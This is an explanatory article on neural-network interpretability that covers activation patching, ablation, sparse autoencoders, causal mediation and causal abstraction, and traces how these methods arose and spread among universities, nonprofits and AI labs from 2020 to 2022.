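# How activation patching and causal abstraction methods spread between universities, nonprofits and AI labs

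## What causal interventions on a neural network are, and who develops them

A causal intervention on a neural network is a deliberate change to a value the network computes while processing an input. A researcher replaces the value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. If the outputs differ, the replaced value affected the output. These methods belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

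Researchers at universities, nonprofits and AI companies have worked on such methods. The companies adopted some of them in their own research, while others stayed mostly academic. Nearly all of the methods are based on one simple experiment, which takes a few terms to describe.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers.

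*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, describes this design in a way that later work often borrows. Every token position has a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward block) transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

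An activation is any number or vector that the model computes while processing an input, such as the output of one attention head or the residual stream after layer 7. Activations vary with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. A gradient measures how quickly a chosen output score would change if an activation changed slightly. One backward pass computes the gradients for all activations at once, whereas testing each intervention directly takes a separate run.

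### Reading an activation and changing it

The easiest way to study a model's activations is to read them, for example with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, when a prompt contains the name John, many activations carry traces of the name, but later layers may use only a few of them.

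Changing an activation shows more directly than probing whether that activation affects the output. The researcher keeps the prompt and the weights fixed and alters one value, so any difference in the output comes from that value. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the two methods can disagree in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations changed the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from these tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the prediction.

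Barez and colleagues make this difference part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. Work qualifies if it examines the model's internals and backs its causal claims with interventions. They also warn that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than showing exactly which mechanism produces it. This caveat applies to all the work described below.

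### One activation patching experiment

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project begun at Anthropic, gives an example on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes only "John gave" to "Mary gave", which makes "John" the right next word.

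1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache (save) all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt as far as some chosen layer.
3. There, at one token position, overwrite the residual stream with the cached clean vector and let the run finish.
4. Record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

The prompt has 14 tokens, so a sweep over every layer and position takes 168 patched runs. Patches before the changed name have no effect, because the two runs are identical up to that point. In the early layers, only a patch at the changed name restores "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, without appearing at the words in between. The experiment thus shows where the model carries the information about who gave the bag but, as Nanda stresses, not what the model computes from it.

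The measure in step 4 is the logit difference. Much of what the model does with this sentence, such as predicting that a name comes next, raises both logits equally and cancels out in the subtraction. The measure also translates into odds, so a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust it more than raw probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

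To compare patches, researchers usually convert the logit difference into a share of the gap between the two prompts. Take some invented numbers: 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt, and 1.5 on the corrupted prompt after one patch. Then

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

and the patch has restored three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 that it fully restored the clean result. Scores near the middle need care. A patch that merely damaged the model, leaving the two names with equal logits, would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5 without carrying any information about Mary. For this reason Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits too. A standing preference for one name also distorts the result. Nanda found that GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit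 towards "John", a third of the whole difference of 3, and removes it by averaging over prompt pairs with the names swapped.

Activation patching can reveal only the parts of a model that process a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that handle the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies the parts that register the language.

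The procedure also works on audio models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) applied it to a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They ran the model on a recording of rain and replaced the first MLP's output with the output cached from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, which changed the model's answer. Patching either of the next two MLPs also changed it.

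### Two directions, and what ablation removes

In the John and Mary experiment, researchers copy clean activations into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. If one patch brings back the clean answer, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Researchers also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is called noising. If a patch breaks the answer, the activation it replaced was necessary.

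The sufficiency and necessity tests can give opposite results on the same network, as a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose that component C gives the right output only if A and B are both right. Restoring either one in a corrupted run has no effect because the other is still wrong, so the sufficiency test misses both. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the output, so the necessity test finds both. If C instead needs only one of them to be right, restoring either in a corrupted run is enough, and the sufficiency test finds both. The necessity test misses them because corrupting one in a clean run leaves the other right. A researcher who runs only one test therefore cannot tell whether a component that shows no effect is unimportant or whether its effect depends on another component.

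Ablation is related to patching but less precise. It removes a component's information without using a carefully matched second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another, random input, which tends to keep the model closer to the states it normally enters.

Real models also contain components that compensate for one another. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components often make up for part of the lost effect, a phenomenon known as self-repair. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the compensation was about 70 percent, so the head looked less than a third as important as it was. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose an explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, based on experiments with four open models on a true-or-false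 task. They argue that many of the compensating components counteract the signal all the time, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded in proportion to how much of the signal they removed, at least within the range of values that the models produce naturally. Zero, mean and resampling ablation remove different amounts, which also vary from prompt to prompt. Two studies can therefore disagree about a component's importance simply because they used different ablation methods.

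### Features and steering

Heads and MLPs are often too coarse a unit, because a single one may handle several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands or millions. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many match a recognisable concept. Rewriting the vector this way loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

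Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing one, to change the model's behaviour. The direction may be an SAE feature, or the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

Features also allow a more precise comparison between what a probe can read from a model and what changes the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split what a truthfulness probe reads in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, into SAE features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depends on them according to its gradients. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing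 features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12 percent against 8.5 percent, so the order of the results is better supported than their size.

### Who does this work

Three groups develop these methods: university researchers; nonprofits and independent researchers; and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People from different groups often write papers together. Of the 29 people who wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, nine listed affiliations with universities, including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. Five listed a frontier lab, three of them Anthropic and two Google DeepMind. Most of the others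 worked at nonprofits such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI and FAR AI, and a couple worked at small companies.

Researchers take their methods with them when they move between groups. Neel Nanda was at Anthropic for the 2021 paper on the residual stream. He started *Attribution Patching* there, finished it in his own time, and was at Google DeepMind by January 2025.

The barrier to entry can be low. Four of the six people who ran Tiwari and colleagues' truthfulness experiment listed a high school as their affiliation. They could do the work because anyone can download Gemma's weights and ready-made SAEs for it. Patching requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not normally give when they offer a model only through a chat window or a programming interface. Outsiders therefore develop and test their methods on open models, often small ones. The lab that owns an unreleased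 frontier model decides whether to apply those methods to it.

### When a method counts as standard in the labs

Research papers use the word "standard" freely. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) calls activation patching standard, and Ahmad and colleagues call ablation standard. Both are referring to common use in the research literature. Standard lab practice is narrower and requires more than one frontier lab to use a method repeatedly on large models, in work that informs decisions about those models, such as whether to release one.

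Each condition guards against a mistaken conclusion. A single paper may reflect one employee's interests, and a method that only one lab uses may reflect that lab's preferences. Success on GPT-2 Small is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger. A lab can also publish good science that doesn't affect what it does with its products. The John and Mary write-up would meet none of the conditions on its own, although its author began it at a frontier lab.

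A lab can use activation patching every day, copying an activation from one run into another and measuring the result, without adopting a theory of what that result proves. Causal abstraction is one such theory, and it states when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a network. The literature already separates the method from the theory. Barez and colleagues cover activation patching in depth but largely leave causal abstraction aside because, they say, it needs a different theoretical framework.

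Names are an unreliable guide to who uses which method. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other terms for activation patching, which has several names because separate groups arrived at it. Cirillo and colleagues add "interchange ablation". Someone who searched a lab's papers only for "interchange intervention" could wrongly conclude that the lab never uses the technique, even if its researchers use it routinely and call it patching.

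## The theory: causal mediation and causal abstraction

Two theories help researchers interpret the number that patching an activation produces. Causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics, splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. Causal abstraction compares the whole network with a simple causal model, such as a short algorithm.

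### Total, direct and indirect effects

A tutoring course may raise exam scores directly, by teaching the material, and indirectly, by getting students to practise more. Practice is a mediator, a variable that carries part of the effect. For a long time, researchers had a general method for separating the direct and indirect effects only in linear models, where each influence adds a fixed amount. In 2001, *Direct and Indirect Effects*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, extended the distinction to nonlinear models.

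Let X be the cause, Z the mediator and Y the outcome, and let X change from a baseline x₀ to a new value x₁. Z(x) is the value that the mediator takes when X is x. Y(x, z) is the outcome when X is x and the mediator is z, and E is an average over people. Pearl's definitions, which *Direct and Indirect Effects: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) restates, are then

- total effect: TE = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]
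- natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]
- natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x₀, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]

The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes but the mediator is held at its baseline value. The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause stays at its baseline but the mediator is set to the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

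To put invented numbers on the example, let the course (X = 1) raise weekly practice from 1 hour to 3, and let the score be Y = 50 + 4X + 5Z + 2XZ. The last term is an interaction: each hour of practice is worth 2 more points to a student who takes the course. The possible scores are:

| | 1 hour of practice | 3 hours of practice |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 55 | 65 |
| Course | 61 | 75 |

The total effect is 75 − 55 = 20, the direct effect is 61 − 55 = 6, and the indirect effect is 65 − 55 = 10. The direct and indirect effects add up to 16, and the remaining 4 points come from the interaction. A student gains those points only by both taking the course and doing the two extra hours, and neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes both changes. Without the term 2XZ, the direct effect would be 4 and the indirect effect 10, which would add up to the total effect of 14.

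The 4 points can be counted in either the indirect or the direct effect. Counting them in the indirect effect leaves a direct effect of 6 and attributes 14 to the extra practice of a student on the course. The indirect effect is 10 if they are counted in the direct effect, which is then also 10 and applies to students who practise for 3 hours. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) makes the general point that, with an interaction, the split is not unique and the direct effect depends on the level of the mediator.

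### The same effects in a network

The terms carry over to the John and Mary experiment, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline:

| Term | In the network |
|---|---|
| Cause X | The prompt: corrupted (x₀) or clean (x₁) |
| Mediator Z | The activation of one neuron or attention head |
| Outcome Y | The logit difference |
| Total effect | Clean run minus corrupted run |
| Natural indirect effect | Corrupted run with the head's clean activation, minus corrupted run |
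| Natural direct effect | Clean run with the head's corrupted activation, minus corrupted run |

A researcher measures the indirect effect by copying a clean activation into a corrupted run. With the earlier invented logit differences of 3 (clean), −3 (corrupted) and 1.5 (patched), the total effect is 6 and the indirect effect is 4.5. The patching score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, which is 0.75.

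That score does not imply that the direct effect is 0.25 of the total. Suppose copying the head's corrupted activation into the clean run leaves a logit difference of 0. The direct effect is then 0 − (−3) = 3, or half of the total, and the two shares add up to 1.25. This can happen when another component carries the same information as the head, so that either one alone can produce much of the effect. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated head, produces interactions of this kind in real language models.

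The toy network with components A, B and C gives the extreme cases. If C requires both A and B, A's direct and indirect effects are both 0, although its total effect is the full difference between the right and wrong outputs. If either A or B is enough for C, A's direct and indirect effects each equal the total effect, so their sum is twice what it should be.

Statisticians need extra assumptions to estimate a natural direct effect because nobody can observe the same student both taking the course and practising as though she had not. With a network, a researcher can create the equivalent case by running the model again with one activation replaced. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to language models in this way in 2020.

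### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, but it doesn't show what the component represents. To test a claim about representation, a researcher first has to write down a hypothesis about the computation. The Stanford AI Lab blog gives the example of a network that adds three numbers correctly. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, then adds the third, and that a particular hidden unit, L3, plays the role of S1.

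Causal abstraction tests this with an interchange intervention. The researcher takes a value computed on one input, the source, and swaps it into a run on another input, the base. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network.

1. Run the algorithm on the base [1, 3, 5]. S1 is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the source [4, 5, 6]. S1 is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base again, but set S1 to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
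4. In the network, copy L3's activation from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 14.

A different network might add the last two numbers first and store that sum in L3. The swap would then replace 8 with 11, and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. Both networks always add correctly, so we could not distinguish them by testing their ordinary answers.

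The example also shows what causal abstraction adds to mediation. When the input changes from [1, 3, 5] to [4, 5, 6], the total effect is 6. If the hypothesis is right, the indirect effect through L3 is 5 and the direct effect is 1, and these add up exactly to the total because addition involves no interaction. In a mediation analysis, L3 would carry five sixths of the effect. For causal abstraction, the algorithm's predictions must also hold for every other pair of inputs, and a single wrong prediction shows that the match is not exact.

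Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. A causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. The low-level model is the network, whose variables are its activations, and the high-level model is the algorithm. An alignment between them has two parts:

- It assigns to each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and the alignment ignores any low-level variables left over.
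- It supplies a rule for translating the values of each group into a value of the high-level variable.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if, for every intervention that the alignment covers,

translate(result of the intervention in the network) = result of the translated intervention in the algorithm.

The alignment is an essential part of the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions does not by itself establish where each high-level variable is in the low-level model.

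### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers can check every case if the network is small enough. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 with two sources. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

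Language models have far too many inputs for that, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (swaps tested)

If the network and the causal model agree on 87 of 100 swaps, the IIA is 0.87. When the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the IIA is just ordinary accuracy. A network can answer every question correctly and still have a low IIA if it reaches its answers in a different way from the causal model.

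The choice of test pairs affects the score. In the adding network, [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 6] have the same S1, so under the algorithm, swapping S1 between them should leave the output unchanged. Even a hidden unit that has no effect on the output would pass that test.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a variable in the network, because single neurons often do not correspond to anything in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that stores two binary inputs in two neurons after rotating them by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34). Copying only the first neuron's value into a run on (0, 0) produces a state that decodes to about (0.88, 0.32), so both inputs change. Undoing the rotation, swapping one coordinate and rotating back changes only one input.

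*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports a similar result for a network that learned hierarchical equality from examples. Researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they could find the variables by rotating a hidden layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation.

### One language for many methods

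In a paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers can use causal abstraction to describe activation patching, path patching, mediation analysis, causal scrubbing, SAEs, DAS, steering and other methods.

In causal abstraction terms, activation patching is an interchange intervention on the low-level model, because it copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher who patches therefore carries out the part of the procedure that involves the network. Adding an algorithm and an alignment between it and the network would turn the experiment into a full test of abstraction.

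For mediation analysis, the high-level model has just three variables: the input X, the mediator Z and the output Y. Take a hidden vector as Z and ignore everything else between input and output. The question is whether the simplified model needs an arrow from X straight to Y, in addition to the chain X → Z → Y. The definitions above settle it. The indirect effect equals the total effect when

Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) = Y(x₁, Z(x₁)).

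The two sides of the equation have the same mediator value and differ only in the input. If the equation holds for every pair of inputs, the input makes no difference once the mediator is fixed, so the extra arrow is unnecessary. Complete mediation is therefore the same as abstraction by a three-variable chain.

Path patching takes two rounds of intervention. To test whether head A affects the output through head B, the researcher runs the base prompt with A's activation from the source, holds selected other components at their base values, and records what B computes. The researcher then runs the base prompt again, replacing only B's activation with the recorded value. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the value it swaps in comes from an earlier interchange intervention. Pearl's paper had already generalised indirect effects to chosen sets of paths.

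The other methods fit less neatly, as Geiger and colleagues themselves explain:

| Method | Description in terms of causal abstraction | Limit of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations between inputs that give a high-level variable the same value | Uses the algorithm only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it |
| SAEs | Translate activations into a new set of variables | Lose some information, so the translation is only approximate |
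| DAS | Learns a rotation that matches directions to high-level variables | Finds only variables that the network encodes linearly |
| Steering | Sets chosen directions to new values | Can produce activations that no real input produces |

Steering fits the framework least well. It can show how to control a network, but Geiger and colleagues say that an analysis without interchange interventions won't show how the network reasons.

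### What the shared language proves

The translations show that the methods are mathematically related. Researchers can use them to recognize when two names, such as activation patching and interchange intervention, refer to the same operation.

The translations do not show that one group learned a method from another, because the framework can include work that its creators had no part in. Geiger and colleagues also describe abstract interpretation as a special case of causal abstraction. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published that technique for analysing computer programs in 1977. Integrated gradients, which scores how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, fits too, although its inventors did not design it as a causal method.

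*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) redescribes causal abstraction, including the search for SAE features, in category theory, a branch of abstract algebra. Again, that doesn't mean the people who developed SAEs were using category theory.

Geiger and colleagues submitted their paper in January 2023 and published it in May 2025, but many of the methods it covers appeared between 2020 and 2023. All eleven authors listed Stanford University or a small research group called Pr(Ai)²R as their affiliation, and none listed a frontier lab. Most of the methods the paper organises already existed, and some came from elsewhere. Showing that a method passed from one group to another requires other evidence, such as citations, shared authors or shared code.

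### The non-linear representation dilemma

The theory also faces an objection about alignments. If a researcher may rotate a network's activations before looking for a variable, it is natural to ask which other transformations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible transformation is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

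- The possible inputs are countable, as text is.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough transformation can therefore act as a lookup table in which every swap gives the output the algorithm requires. The match then results from the transformation and is no evidence of how the network computes.

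Experiments showed that such transformations can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a family of open language models, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. Using a small neural network as the non-linear transformation, they reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained models with random weights. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer transformation gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. So even the condition that the network solves the task was unnecessary in these experiments.

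Linear transformations gave more sensible results, with scores that roughly followed the model's actual ability as it trained. But a network may encode some variables non-linearly, and a search limited to linear transformations would miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma: no principle determines how broad a class of transformations to allow, when a narrow class may miss real structure and a broad one finds structure everywhere. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise a compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

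Researchers disagree about how often the dilemma arises. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that small recurrent networks do this, but wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model.

### Restricting the alignment

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to an old philosophical argument, associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system runs almost any program. They keep the loose definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, because even a contrived alignment gives perfect control over the network's behaviour on the inputs it covers, but they deny that every such alignment explains the behaviour. A good explanation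 also predicts what the network will do with new inputs, and an alignment can do that only if it relies on representations that the network itself uses. Alignments therefore need stricter limits, which may differ between kinds of network and task.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the non-linear transformation had a low IIA. Testing on new kinds of input therefore exposes at least some false matches. A random split of similar sentences is a weaker check, which the learned transformations passed.

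Linear restrictions do not completely solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy. The proposed algorithm has a carry variable, which is true when the last digits add up to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found no carry variable in the model using rotations, but they found one that produced the right changes when they used a slightly more flexible linear map, which could also stretch and skew two dimensions.

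The model was probably not using it. Within those two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The map had joined two directions that the model does not connect. When the researchers removed both dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent. This is strong evidence but not proof, because self-repair could hide some of the damage.

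The same kind of map also found a false variable in the model Pythia-1b. It appeared to show that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". *Parasite Features* proves that linear maps can create such variables under fairly mild conditions, and that pure rotations can under stricter ones. A high IIA is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful match, even with a linear map.

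These objections apply to methods that search for an alignment. Copying the whole output of an attention head from one run to another involves no learned map, so there is nothing to overfit.

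## The publication record: separate inventions of patching, 2020 to 2023

Copying an activation from one model run into another takes only a few lines of code, and several research groups thought of it or adopted it between 2020 and 2023. They gave it different names and used it to answer different questions. The dates, affiliations, citations and acknowledgements in their papers are fairly good evidence of who published what first, but weaker evidence of where each group got the idea.

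### Two papers from April 2020

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit two papers from April 2020 with first applying activation patching to neural networks. Both papers cite an earlier study that altered activations, in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's hidden states and so improved its grammar. Heimersheim and Nanda also count a 2019 paper by Soulos and colleagues as a variant of patching, so the credit depends partly on how strictly one defines the technique.

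Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes. Most of them worked at Harvard, the Technion or Tel Aviv University, but Vig did the work at the Palo Alto Research Center, a corporate laboratory. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man".

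The first experiment used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 Small, changing 4 percent of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. A second experiment changed attention weights on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads matched the effect of changing all 144.

One result from Vig and colleagues depends heavily on their choice of measure, which was a ratio. In GPT-2 Small, changing all the neurons together had an average effect of 112.3, while the effects of changing them one at a time added up to only 4.0. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another, but independent effects on a ratio multiply, so a gap like this can appear without any reinforcement. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4 percent independently, their separate effects would add up to 4, and together they would raise the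 ratio about fiftyfold. Later researchers prefer the logit difference, which avoids this problem because contributions to it add.

The other paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), tested whether a model had learned a particular algorithm. Geiger, Richardson and Potts wrote it at Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without "not", the sentence about flowers implies the one about plants. A short algorithm solves every such case by working out which of the two nouns is more general, storing the result in a variable, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

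They trained BERT, a transformer from Google, until it did the task well, and chose one of 36 places where it might store the variable. Then they copied the vector at that place between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps, and called each swap an interchange intervention. The algorithm predicts which swaps should reverse the model's answer. A search found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, within which every swap had the predicted result. Chance would almost never produce a matching group of more than 20, but even the largest group made up less than 4 percent of the examples.

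These two papers are the best candidates for separate invention. Vig and colleagues started from Pearl's mediation analysis and wanted to measure an effect. Geiger and colleagues started from the idea that an algorithm is a causal model and wanted to know whether a network matched one. The Stanford paper cites the gender-bias paper, but Geiger and colleagues could have added the citation in a revision, so it does not show whether they knew of the other work when they designed their own.

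### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

The next step had a clear academic ancestry. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model stores facts. They worked at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion, they said that they were building on Vig's mediation analysis, and one of them, Yonatan Belinkov, had co-written it. Their method, causal tracing, needs only one prompt:

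1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random Gaussian noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restore one activation to its clean value, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

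In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single residual stream vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

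They tested this by editing the model's weights, using a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix W in a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table, in which a vector k that represents the subject retrieves a vector v that represents what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers record k from the model's activations and search for a v that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace W with

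W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. C, which is estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the vectors that normally reach this matrix. Including C keeps changes to other lookups small.

The researchers inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and compared ROME with fine-tuning, which means further training on the new fact. The scores are percentages of cases:

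| Method | Model prefers the new fact | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects keep their own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limits on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Edits worked best on the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly the location causal tracing had identified. This supports the lookup hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because an edit in one place can override a fact that the model stores somewhere else.

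### Path patching and the indirect object circuit

The safety community's main contribution came in November 2022 from Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They called this task indirect object identification. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences.

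If a researcher patches one head in the ordinary way, the change spreads through every later component, and the result mixes all these routes. Path patching separates them in two rounds of intervention. The first isolates what one component, the sender, passes directly to another, the receiver, and the second measures how much that affects the logit difference. In Redwood's version, the sender's replacement value came from a copy of the sentence with three unrelated names. Every other attention head kept its original value in the first round, so the change could not travel through it.

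Wang and colleagues applied this backwards from the output. They first found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that copy a name into the prediction. Using those as receivers, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. One step further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. By patching from altered sentences, they also found that the four steering heads rely more on where the repeated name first appeared (an effect of about 2.3 logits) than on which name it was (about 1).

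To test the circuit, the researchers replaced every head outside it with its average activation. The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference of 3.56. However, a smaller circuit that left out several groups of heads came even closer to the full model on this measure of faithfulness. The researchers therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. Random removals raised no problems, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, so the explanation is incomplete by the researchers' own test.

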